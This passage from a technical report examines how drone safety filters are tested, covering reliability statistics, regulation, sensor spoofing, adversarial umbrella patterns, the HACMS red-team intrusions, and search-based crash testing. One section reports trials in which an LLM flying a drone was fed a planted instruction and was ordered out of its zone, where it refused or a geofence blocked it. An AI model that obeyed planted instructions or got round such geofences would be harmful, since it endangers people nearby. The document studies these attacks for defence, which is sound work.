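The starting figure is a judgement, which some engineers dislike. Someone who puts the chance of a flaw at 50% before a clean trial with d at 50% will still put it at 33% afterwards. But people with different starting figures can agree on how strong the evidence is, because a clean trial multiplies each person's odds of a flaw by 1 − d. A developer can therefore publish an estimate of d and let readers supply their own π.

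### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers debated what failure-free tests can prove about aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone ran drone crash trials. Civil airliners are commonly required to have catastrophic failure conditions less than once in a billion flight hours. In the early 1990s, Littlewood and Strigini in Europe and Butler and Finelli at NASA separately argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that complex software meets such a target.

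Littlewood and Strigini consider the best possible news, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program, they derive the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a clean record justifies only even odds of another clean period of the same length. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first watch a billion hours of perfect operation. The 108 flights in the proposed trial last at most a minute each, or at most 1.8 hours altogether. Even if they were typical of ordinary use, they would justify less than a 2% chance of surviving the next 100 hours.

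An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In their example, someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it beforehand.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar result by calculating how long testers would have to wait for a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or over a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

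Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure grew from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, but the total test time grew faster, from 6,380 units to 74,364. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long period of running without failure afterwards would give much confidence that it hasn't.

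Testers can multiply the failure rates of a drone's layers of protection only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the planner issues a dangerous command on one flight in 1,000, and the safety filter fails to stop one dangerous command in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the drone will crash about once in a million flights, a rate calculated from two figures that testers could plausibly establish. But a planner and a filter that use the same state estimate can fail together.

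Butler and Finelli examine this problem for systems in which several versions of a program vote on each output. They describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable.

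#### Replies to the argument

One reply is that most systems don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can measure low and moderate reliability, and a laboratory can show a crash rate below 1% in a defined kind of flight with about 300 independent flights without a crash. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they complained that even supporters thought they had set a fixed numerical limit. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

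Designers can also build the system so that its software doesn't need to be so reliable. The 1993 paper gives the example of guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, which didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability. Similarly, a drone that is too light to injure anybody, or that flies behind a net, relies less on its filter for safety.

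Simulation is the most important practical reply, because computers can now run far more tests than anyone could have contemplated in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge the improvement but argue that it moves the doubt to the software that supplies the test conditions and the software that decides whether each result is correct. A million simulated flights without a crash give a very small upper bound on the simulated drone's probability of crashing. If the simulator has no radio delay, that bound doesn't apply to a real drone that has one.

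A mathematical proof can show that a particular kind of failure is impossible, not just rare, if the proof is correct and its assumptions hold. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating such evidence as raising the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults. This fits the calculation with detection probability, in which π is the chance of a flaw. A good proof about a safety filter justifies a low π before anyone flies, and a trial in which nobody manages a crash then lowers it further. But π can't fall to zero, because the real drone may not match the one in the proof.

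Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether, arguing that nobody can measure them and that asking for them encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) covers cases where an expert is fairly sure, but not certain, of a claim about the probability of failure. The remaining doubt can matter more than the claim. For example, an engineer may be 99% confident that a filter fails less than once in 100,000 flights. If the filter might otherwise fail on every flight, the most cautious estimate of the chance of failure on the next flight is just over 1%.

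### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators require flight hours, but too few to prove statistically that the failure rate is very low. ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair businesses, quotes the American rule in a training quiz. Flight tests for a new aircraft type must include at least 300 hours of operation if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type that no certified aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours for other aircraft. The rule does not set a maximum failure rate.

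If the failure rate is constant, the 95% upper bound on it after T hours without a failure is about 3/T per hour. An aircraft that completed all 150 hours without a failure would therefore have a bound of one failure in 50 hours, and 300 hours would lower it to one in 100. Neither result would be enough on its own to show that an airliner is safe. The flights can still expose faults that appear in realistic operation, such as wear and overheating, which a one-minute attack on a drone would probably miss. Much of the authorities' confidence comes from design analysis and inspection.

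The FAA has adapted this approach for some drones in what it calls durability and reliability testing. In its criteria for Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone, the FAA (2022) ties the tests to the limits on where and how the drone may operate, rather than to population density as it first proposed. This brings the tests closer to the drone's operational profile, whereas a crash trial deliberately departs from it.

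The criteria leave much of the detail to a separate "means of compliance", an agreed method for showing that a drone meets them. When a pilots' organisation asked for specific requirements on geofencing and on avoiding aircraft and other hazards, the FAA replied that these were too specific for general criteria. A standard from the industry body ASTM (2020) limits the durability and reliability method to low-risk, electrically powered drones that stay within 400 feet of the ground and away from open-air crowds, with no more than 20 aircraft per pilot.

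These rules may soon change for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the proposed Part 108 would replace traditional type certification for such drones with industry standards that the FAA accepts. Manufacturers would test against those standards and submit a declaration of compliance. Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. Until the FAA publishes it, nobody can say how much flying, if any, it will require.

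Regulators long ago stopped asking for a measured failure rate for airliner software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry guidance of the time, according to which methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. The guidance therefore specified good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this leaves the strict target in place while accepting evidence that can't show whether the software meets it.

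The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives testing a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for systems at its highest safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Twenty-seven trials and no rate

Ramos Silva and Burke show how to report a small number of real tests without claiming too much. In August 2026, they used LLMs to command real quadcopters inside a netted cage, with a human safety pilot ready to take over by radio. Of the 27 trials they scored, 25 passed. In the two that failed, the LLM itself abandoned the task. They describe the trials as "demonstrations rather than a rate" and calculate no confidence interval.

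The researchers could have calculated a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which for two failures in 27 independent trials is about 22%. But the trials included a simple hover, a one-metre move in a direction chosen by an imaginary roll of a die, and an attempt to trick the LLM with a planted instruction. In that last trial the LLM refused and the drone never armed its motors, so there was no flight. A single percentage for such a mixture would not predict the result of any particular task. The researchers give 95% intervals for their simulated missions, which they repeated five times for each model on each of two autopilots, and they never combine the real trials with the simulated ones.

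The researchers are also open about counting successes by combination of LLM and aircraft rather than by attempt. LLMs from five companies completed the die-roll task on both aircraft, so all ten combinations succeeded, but this took twenty attempts, between one and four for each combination. The researchers published transcripts of the failed attempts too, including some they left out of every count.

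When no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate depends on which trials are counted. In 110 simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke ordered an LLM to fly the drone far outside its permitted zone, and the drone never left. In 48 trials the LLM refused in words and sent no command. In the other 62 it sent the command, and a geofence on the server blocked it. The researchers score the results in two ways, counting either every trial in which the dangerous flight didn't happen or only those in which the geofence had to stop it. The zero-failure bound is 2.7% for all 110 trials and 4.7% for the 62, which are the only ones that test the geofence. Both figures assume the trials are independent, which is doubtful because all 110 came from eleven model configurations. Counting each configuration once gives a bound of 24%.

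If a pilot spends a flight circling in the middle of the room, the drone won't crash, but the flight doesn't test the filter. The team can use the log of nominal commands to work out which flights would have ended in a crash without the filter. If only 60 of the 108 flights would have, the upper bound on the filter's failure rate rises from 2.7% to 4.9%.

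## Which crashes can the pilot not cause?

An autonomous drone's failure can start in four places: the commands someone sends it, its surroundings, the sensors that measure those surroundings, or the software that turns measurements and commands into motor speeds. The pilot in a crash trial controls only the commands, though hard flying sometimes disturbs the sensors too. A steep dive, for example, pushed the Delft drone's accelerometer to the top of its range. But the pilot can't produce a gust of wind, falsify a reading or rewrite the code. If a flaw causes a crash only when one of those things happens, the trial is very unlikely to reveal it, and a trial without crashes barely changes how likely the flaw is to exist.

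The outdoor tests mentioned earlier show how much this leaves out. Carnegie Mellon University ran them in 2020, and a camera-guided drone with a CBF filter failed to stay safe on 4 of 16 flights. *"Provably Safe" in the Wild* gives three main reasons: the state estimate suddenly went wrong, outside disturbances exceeded what the designers had allowed for, and the drone responded late to the software's acceleration commands. A pilot could expose the late response by flying fast, as in the earlier wall example, but the other two causes came from the sensors and the surroundings.

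Sixteen flights are too few to give a useful failure rate. If the flights were independent, the 95% range for the true rate is about 7% to 52%. The causes of the failures are more informative, because many indoor trials exclude two of them by using still air and motion capture.

### Surroundings

A crash can require both a bold pilot and bad luck with the wind. The drone in the wall example brakes at 5 m/s² and, with no radio delay, stops 0.3 m short of the wall from any speed. If a tailwind cuts its braking to 4 m/s², the drone still stops about 7 cm short when flying at 3 m/s. At 5 m/s, it needs 3.1 m to stop but starts braking only 2.8 m away, so it hits the wall at 1.6 m/s. If a gust that strong is blowing during one run in 100, a pilot who makes 30 fast runs has a 74% chance of never meeting one, and a pilot flying indoors will never meet one.

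Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested hostile commands and an unexpected wind on drones with the same kind of protection. A learned controller handled the drone's vertical movement and kept learning by trial and error during flight. A safety controller took over whenever the drone reached the edge of its safe set. To compute that set, the researchers assumed that disturbances always push in the worst direction, up to a fixed strength. If the real disturbance stays below that strength, the safety controller can keep the drone from hitting the floor or the ceiling.

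Their first experiment resembled a crash trial with a very bad pilot. The researchers set every weight in the learned controller to zero and started it in mid-air, so its first action was to let the drone fall. The safety controller commanded full thrust and stopped the drone a little above the floor. It kept intervening while the learned controller improved, and the drone never crashed. After about a minute, the drone was roughly following its target heights, one of which was only 10 cm from the floor.

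A fan caused crashes despite the same kind of protection. The team used a lighter drone and allowed for vertical disturbances of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew mostly sideways. The drone's stabilising software used some of the motors' capacity to resist the sideways push, which altered the vertical motion in a way that the model did not include. The drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the safety controller was running and the drone had only been told to follow a slow up-and-down path.

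The researchers also flew the drone with an extra check on the model itself:

1. The software measured the disturbance during flight and compared it with the range that the safe set allowed for.
2. From the recent measurements, it calculated the probability that the disturbance near the drone's current state still fell inside that range.
3. If the probability dropped below a preset level, the safety controller took over, even though the drone was still inside its safe set.

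With this check, the drone left the fan's airflow and stayed out for the rest of the flight. Designers have to choose the preset level carefully, because a high level lets small deviations trigger the safety controller and a low one may make it act too late.

The check also needs some warning, because its mathematics assumes that the disturbance changes gradually from one state to the next. The fan suited this assumption because the drone met weak airflow before strong airflow as it descended. A gust at the corner of a building might arrive with much less warning. Fisac and colleagues plot one flight with the check and one without, both using motion capture and testing only vertical movement. The comparison shows that such a check can prevent a crash, but not how often it would.

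No pilot, however skilled, would have revealed this weakness in still air. Experimenters can add a fan to a crash trial, but then the result depends on where they put it, and the pilot can only use the wind it produces.

Moving obstacles are also outside the pilot's control. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses only cameras to keep fast aircraft apart. Two members of the team had worked on the Carnegie Mellon tests. The system bases its CBFs on what the cameras perceive, and the researchers claim provable guarantees of separation. Such guarantees can cover only aircraft that the cameras detect. To attack such a system, a pilot would need a second aircraft and someone willing to fly it on a collision course.

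### Sensors

A safety filter can do every calculation correctly and still let the drone crash if it receives a wrong position. If the estimate in the wall example puts the drone half a metre farther from the wall than it is, the error uses up the 0.3 m margin and another 0.2 m of stopping distance. The drone then starts to brake 0.2 m too late and hits the wall, whatever its speed. A cautious pilot would discover this fault as easily as a bold one, but only if the error were present during the trial.

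Errors like this occur without any attacker. *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2022) describes a four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line. With an ordinary CBF, the robot crossed the line because of errors in its stereo vision. A filter with a built-in allowance for error kept it safe but was overcautious, and a third version avoided both problems by estimating the size of the error as the robot moved. Misyats and colleagues, whose drone survived its hallway trial, still call using filters like theirs with outward-facing sensors an open challenge.

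#### Falsified readings

An attacker can also create the error. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) flew a quadrotor round a course inside a square 6 m wide, with an ordinary CBF filter to keep it inside. The corners of the course were 20 cm inside the boundary, so a drone that followed its commands accurately would have stayed in the square without the filter. The researchers then corrupted a single position reading by freezing it, adding random noise, scaling it down or shifting it by a fixed amount.

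The drone left the square in three of the four cases, staying inside only in the noise case. In simulation it left in two, because the shift used there was smaller and did not exceed the filter's buffer. As with a wall in the wrong place on the map, a reading that puts the drone too close to the middle keeps the barrier value positive after the drone has crossed the edge.

Tan and colleagues designed a filter for this situation. It receives two copies of the drone's position and velocity along each horizontal axis, eight readings in all, and assumes that at most one is false:

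1. The software leaves out each reading in turn.
2. Each time, it looks for a state that fits the remaining readings over the last few moments, given the commands sent and a model of how the drone moves.
3. If no state fits within the expected noise, it discards that possibility.
4. It chooses the command closest to the nominal one that is safe for every state still in play.

With this filter running, the drone stayed in or returned to the square in every case. When the reading was shifted, the drone kept farther from one edge than necessary because the filter allowed for several possible positions at once.

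These flights tested only attacks in which the team altered data in software, and the two sets of readings were exact copies of one estimate. Two real sets of sensors would disagree slightly even without an attacker, which makes a false reading harder to identify. Tan and colleagues leave independent estimates and physical attacks on sensors to future work. Their proof also requires that a safe command always exists, which they say is hard to verify in general. When the software finds no safe command, it commands zero velocity.

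#### An umbrella that draws drones closer

Some attacks need no access to the drone's electronics. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, studied consumer drones that follow a person automatically. In each camera image, a neural network draws a box around the person, and the drone moves to keep the box centred and the same size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away, and the drone flies closer. The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas that made the network draw too small a box, so the drone approached when the person opened the umbrella.

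The team made ten flights with each of three commercial drones:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | "Crash" (within 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

A distance of 9 m is close enough to capture the drone with a net gun, and 6 m is close enough for a known attack on its cameras. The crash column uses a distance of half a metre, close enough for the person to hit the drone with the umbrella, so its percentages may include approaches without contact. The researchers do report real collisions by the two lighter drones, which flew at the apparently shrinking target at relatively high speed.

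The Mini 4 Pro's 0% crash rate doesn't show that it is immune. Ten flights without a crash give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the true rate, and this drone began six times farther away than the others. Xie and colleagues suspect that it checks the state of its tracking in ways that the lighter models don't. Tom's Hardware's *California scientists 'FlyTrap attack' on DJI drones demonstrated* reports that the demonstration works on all three drones, which is true of drawing them closer but not of crashing them.

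The paper also reports a 100% success rate from a different experiment. The researchers built their own drone and designed umbrellas with full knowledge of its tracking network. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward instead of letting it fly, until the box had returned to its original size. This shows where the tracking error would lead but leaves out momentum and the rest of the flight control. The attack was less reliable when the researchers lacked full knowledge of the tracking network, and only one of the umbrella designs fooled all three commercial drones.

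Software that looks for suspicious tracking can help, but it helps less against an attacker who has studied it. On recorded video, one such defence detected 60.7% of attacks that used the basic pattern, but only 2.8% when Xie and colleagues designed the pattern to evade it.

A pilot could not have caused these approaches with the sticks, because taking the controls replaces the tracking software that the umbrella affects. A crash trial could still provide some relevant evidence if the drone had a separate safety filter that measured distance without using the tracking network. Such a filter might stop the drone before it reached the umbrella, and a pilot can test whether it stops the drone in front of other objects.

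### Software

Even a hostile pilot who makes the drone fly badly is using the software as its designers intended. An intruder may instead send messages the designers never expected, or run new code on the drone. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which finished in 2017, set out to prevent such intrusions. It worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

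The programme began with a red team of professional testers trying to break into its vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the testers had six weeks of unrestricted access to the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues), the red team also broke into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components.

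The HACMS engineers rebuilt the software with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has stated properties. By the end of the first 18-month phase, they had proved three things about the quadcopter:

- Its code is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that work by reading or overwriting the wrong part of memory.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
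- Any valid message that reaches it will eventually take effect in the motor controller.

The red team had another six weeks with the complete source code and design documents, this time to disrupt the drone by radio, but failed. In the second phase, the engineers split the software on one of the drone's computers into two partitions, one for critical functions and one for ordinary camera software. An operating-system core called seL4 kept the two apart. Its developers had proved that it follows its specification, using about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code.

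The testers then received full administrator rights inside the camera partition. This is a much harder test than an attack from outside, because the intruder already controls part of the system. After six weeks they still couldn't get out of the partition or affect the flight. When they attacked from there during a flight of the quadcopter, they destroyed the camera software, but the drone kept flying normally. DARPA's own account, *HACMS*, describes a similar failed attack on the Little Bird helicopter while two test pilots were on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how it handled.

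In the last phase, attacks came through a compromised maintenance device and through camera software that already contained malicious code. The upgraded helicopter resisted both. The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, describes the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack". However, the programme excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Its engineers also accepted that anyone can jam a radio link and that they had no straightforward defence against someone who steals an authorised user's identity.

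These proofs, like those behind safety filters, depend on their assumptions. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a program that translates source code into processor instructions and has a proof of correctness. Automated tests found bugs only in a part that the proof did not cover and in CompCert's model of the hardware. The testers found no wrong translations in the proved part after about six years of processor time. Anyone planning an attack on a drone with a proven filter would therefore do better to target the proof's assumptions.

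#### The public attempts at DEF CON

On 6 August 2021, DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and let anyone try to break in. The programme manager, Ray Richards, said that none succeeded, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Attackers could get into the video camera's software and do what they liked there, but could not go on to reach command and control. Gernot Heiser (2021), who had worked on seL4 and the quadcopter, announced that seL4 had "defeated the hackers comprehensively".

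The event is weaker evidence than the announcement implies. Neither DARPA nor the magazine gives the number of participants or the hours they spent, though DARPA gave both for its bug bounty. Six weeks of work by professionals with the source code and administrator rights is a better test than a convention. The public failed to take over the drone, but they couldn't have crashed it in any case, because DARPA had disabled its ability to fly, partly to comply with flight safety rules.

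### Why resisting takeover doesn't prevent collisions

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They thought it a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user might want to do with a military drone. Their proofs therefore concern who gives the orders and whether the messages are well formed. None of the three properties above would stop an authorised pilot from flying the quadcopter into a wall. The third would help the pilot do so, since it ensures that a valid command reaching the drone takes effect.

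The engineers added one restriction in the last phase, a geofence that overrides other behaviour to keep the aircraft inside a defined area, even if an attack or a software error would otherwise send it out. The geofence would stop a pilot from flying the drone away, but it wouldn't prevent a collision with a building inside the area.

Even if a filter stops every pilot in a crash trial, the drone may still be open to anyone with a radio. How much the trial shows about an intruder depends on where they get in. Someone who only takes over the remote control is like another hostile pilot, because the filter still checks every command, but an intruder who enters below the filter can avoid it. In the Stanford trial, for example, an intruder on the Wi-Fi link could have bypassed the filter by sending commands straight to the drone. An intruder who can change the drone's code could switch the filter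 off.

The two goals can conflict. Fisher and colleagues think the original quadcopter was easy to hijack because its manufacturer cared more about making sure somebody could always control it than about keeping strangers out. That priority makes sense if the main danger is a drone that no longer responds to anyone.

A drone that has to withstand both a hostile pilot and an intruder needs two kinds of protection and evidence for each. The Little Bird's geofence combined the two. Engineers proved that its code was correct, and seL4 protected that code from tampering. seL4 could protect an obstacle-avoidance filter in the same way, but someone would still have to test whether the filter stopped the aircraft before it hit a wall.

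### What is within the pilot's reach

Experimenters can add wind or a second aircraft so that a trial covers more causes of failure, but some causes need a different kind of test. In the table, "by luck" means that the cause must happen to be present while the pilot is flying. "Never" applies to an ordinary trial, in which the pilot can use only the sticks and all the obstacles are stationary.

| Cause of failure | Route | Can the pilot trigger it? | What it takes |
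|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between a command and the drone's response | Commands | Yes | A fast run at an obstacle |
| No permitted command in a narrowing gap | Commands | Yes | A fast, well-aimed run |
| Obstacle missing from the map | Surroundings | Yes, if the pilot knows what the cameras have seen; otherwise by luck | Flight into an unmapped space that the filter treats as free |
| Wind stronger than the design allows for | Surroundings | By luck | A gust during a demanding manoeuvre |
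| Moving obstacle or another aircraft | Surroundings | Never | Somebody or something else in the drone's path |
| Acceleration beyond the sensor's range | Sensors | Yes, if the filter permits the manoeuvre | A violent manoeuvre, such as a steep dive |
| Sudden error in the state estimate | Sensors | By luck | An error that occurs near an obstacle |
| Falsified sensor reading | Sensors | Never | Interference with a sensor or its data |
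| Printed pattern that misleads a tracking network | Sensors | Never | A drone in tracking mode and a person with the pattern |
| Programming error that valid commands can set off | Software | By luck | An unusual combination of commands |
| Forged or malformed radio message | Software | Never | Access to the radio link |
| Malicious code in a camera or maintenance device | Software | Never | Access to the supply chain or the workshop |

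## How does systematic testing look for crashes, and how do pilots compare?

No team can try every command a pilot might send. A drone's remote control usually has four stick axes, which make the drone climb, turn, tilt forwards or back, and tilt sideways. Suppose each axis has ten levels and the pilot can change all four twice a second. Each change offers 10^4 combinations, and a ten-second flight has 20 changes, so the number of possible command sequences is

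(10^4)^20 = 10^80

A computer that had simulated a billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than one in 10^53 of them. The figure covers only one starting position, still air and one arrangement of obstacles.

Many of these sequences have nearly the same effect because a drone can't respond to every quick movement of the control sticks. A tester therefore needs a procedure for choosing the few worth trying. The main procedures range from repeating one hostile command to calculating the effect of every possible command at once.

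### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a stated set of cases that the tests have exercised. The set can consist of lines of code, flight modes or kinds of manoeuvre, so a tester who reports a percentage needs to say which. For runs at obstacles, a team might distinguish two speed bands (up to 2 m/s, and 2 to 4 m/s), five directions of approach, five obstacles, and whether the pilot holds the stick forward or lets go early. That makes 2 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 100 combinations. A hundred flights could cover all of them or repeat just one, so the number of flights doesn't measure coverage.

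Even full coverage can miss a fault inside a cell. The 0.1-second delay in the earlier wall example causes a crash only above 3 m/s. If the pilot made every run in the faster band at 2.5 m/s, the team could report 100% coverage without seeing the fault. Narrower bands would help, but halving the bands for ten variables multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024), in *HIFuzz*, built a set of this kind for mistakes by the person supervising an autonomous drone. The name comes from fuzzing, in which software feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. The team started from two real incidents. In one, its own drone broke through a geofence and climbed to 734 feet, partly because the supervising pilot had left the throttle slightly above neutral. The researchers then varied the flight mode, the stage of the flight,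 the throttle position, the wind, the geofence settings and the person's action. This gave about 160,524 combinations, without counting differences in exact timing. They worked through them in stages:

1. A program standing in for the pilot made 700 simulated flights. Software marked a flight as abnormal if, for example, the drone flew too high, landed too fast or didn't finish its mission.
2. Software sorted the results into nine clusters, and the researchers picked 29 tests from the middles and edges of the clusters.
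3. Two researchers repeated those 29 tests in simulation, using a real handheld controller and following prompts from a phone app.
4. Four reviewers judged the outcomes and classed 19 of the 29 as problematic.

The 700 flights covered 0.4% of the combinations. Many combinations probably lead to the same behaviour, as the nine clusters suggest, but nobody knows what the rest would have added. The third stage also showed why the combinations have to include the drone's situation as well as the person's action. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that kills the motors. One drone landed at once, as it should have, and another flew back to its launch point. In the third test, the pilot's commands conflicted with those of the autonomous software until the drone crashed.

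### Scripts and random samples

The simplest way to look for crashes is to choose the command that looks most dangerous and run it many times. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* tested such an attack, the constant forward push described earlier. It caused at least a few collisions in every set of 1,000 simulated flights, despite the learned filter.

The simulated drone could accelerate in any direction without tilting first, so the researchers added a delay in some sets to stand in for the tilt. Those sets are the most relevant to a real drone, and they had the lowest success rate for each number of pillars.

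A script shows how a drone responds to one command in one kind of setting. Relying on it means assuming that the designer has guessed the worst command correctly. For example, a constant push in one direction can't expose a fault that appears only when the pilot slams the stick from one side to the other.

Random sampling doesn't depend on such a guess. The same researchers also tested their neural network on 1,000 laser observations held out of its training, pairing each with 256 random states of the drone. The learned barrier broke the CBF condition in 1.133% of these 256,000 combinations, or about 2,900 times. The proof behind the filter assumes that this never happens, so its assumption is false for this network, although a violation in a single state doesn't mean that a crash would follow.

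If a team draws whole flights at random and none of them fails, the result puts a statistical limit on the failure rate of flights drawn the same way, as an earlier section explained. But random stick movements are a weak attack. With ten levels and two changes a second, the forward stick would stay at its top level for a given two seconds only once in 10,000 attempts. Most of the time the movements partly cancel out, and the drone never builds up much speed. Testers can tell the program to hold each command for longer, but then they are again guessing what will cause a crash.

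### Following the margin

Falsification is a search guided by how close each attempt came to failing. It needs a formal requirement, such as "the drone stays at least m metres from every obstacle throughout the flight". From this the software calculates a single number for each flight:

ρ = the smallest value of d(t) − m during the flight

Here d(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t. If ρ is negative, the drone has broken the requirement. The search then runs like this:

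1. Simulate a flight with some sequence of commands and calculate ρ.
2. Change the sequence slightly and simulate again.
3. Keep the change if ρ has fallen. Otherwise discard it, or occasionally keep it anyway to avoid getting stuck.
4. Stop when ρ drops below zero or the budget of simulations runs out.

The wall example shows why this can be more informative than counting crashes. With m set to zero, a run at 1 m/s ends 20 cm from the wall and a run at 2 m/s ends 10 cm from it. Neither is a crash, so counting crashes would not distinguish them. But the margin shrinks by 10 cm when the speed rises by 1 m/s, so these two harmless flights suggest that the drone could reach the wall at about 3 m/s. The cautious pilot's flight log also contained margins from a hundred runs, but all were at 2 m/s, so it couldn't show this trend.

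Successful falsification produces a command sequence that anyone can replay in the same simulator. Failing to find a crash doesn't guarantee that there are none, because the search may have looked in the wrong place. Falsification works best if ρ changes gradually as the commands change. If a program freezes after one particular change of flight mode, the margin may not shrink beforehand. A search can also settle on the worst run at a flat wall and never try the narrow gap beside it, so testers usually start the search from several different places.

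### The likeliest way to crash

Falsification may return a crash that needs a hurricane. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed to look for collisions between simulated aircraft, searches for the most probable failure instead. The simulation advances in short steps. At each one, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error, and looks up how likely that disturbance is. At the end of the flight it calculates a score:

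score = the sum of log(pₜ) over all steps − a penalty if the drone didn't crash

where pₜ is the probability of the disturbance chosen at step t. The penalty is large, and it grows with the distance by which the drone missed the obstacle, so near misses score better than comfortable flights. Over many simulations, the algorithm learns which choices lead to high scores.

Suppose one crash needs a single gust with a probability of 1 in 100, and another needs three such gusts in a row. If the gusts are independent and everything else is equal, the first crash scores −4.6 and the second −13.8. The algorithm ranks the first higher, and engineers should fix that one sooner. The algorithm can't prove that the crash it ranks highest is the most likely one possible, only that it is the most likely of those it tried.

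The score also depends on the probabilities it is given. Engineers can estimate these for wind from weather records, but nobody has a sensible estimate of how likely a hostile pilot is to make each stick movement. One solution is to take the probabilities from recordings of ordinary flights. The search then looks for the most ordinary-looking commands that end in a crash, which is useful for judging the risk in normal use but little help in judging the risk from deliberate attacks.

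### Moving the obstacles instead of the sticks

A search can also keep the commands fixed and change the drone's surroundings. Since 2024, the workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) has held a competition for programs that do this. The programs test PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to the PX4 autopilot that uses a camera to plan a route around obstacles. No person flies the simulated drone, so the competition tests the planner, which a pilot replaces in a crash trial.

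*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round. Each program could place up to four boxes along a planned flight, simulate the result and adjust the boxes, using at most 200 simulations for each of six missions. The boxes had to leave the drone a way through. A test counted as a failure if the drone came within 1.5 m of a box, and closer approaches earned more points. To work out the scores, the organisers took up to 20 tests from each program for each mission and ran every test five times.

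| Program | How it chose the boxes | Failing tests it reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | A neural network trained to generate layouts | 414 | 53.69 |
| TUMB | A tree search that adds and adjusts one box at a time | 707 | 52.00 |
| CAMBA | Altered pairs of boxes, guided by earlier flight logs | 234 | 41.11 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | A search for failures of as many kinds as possible | 83 | 21.31 |
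| AmbieGen | Evolution towards layouts that need long detours | 358 | 18.47 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | Step-by-step changes that bring the drone closer | 43 | 9.67 |
| TAIiST | A large language model | 88 | 5.81 |

TUMB reported the most failures but came second, because the organisers' score also rewarded layouts that were simple, quick to run and different from each other. On one mission, its 69 reported tests earned only 0.12 points.

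The second SBFT round had only two entries, according to *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025). In a sister competition at a software-testing conference the same year, one entry, *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025), placed obstacles by Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. The overall winner of both competitions, described in Shrinah and Eder's *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), relied more on knowledge of the planner. It lays the first box across the route with a third of its length on one side, so that the planner will tend to go round that side. A second box, at right angles, then forces the drone into an S-shaped turn close to both.

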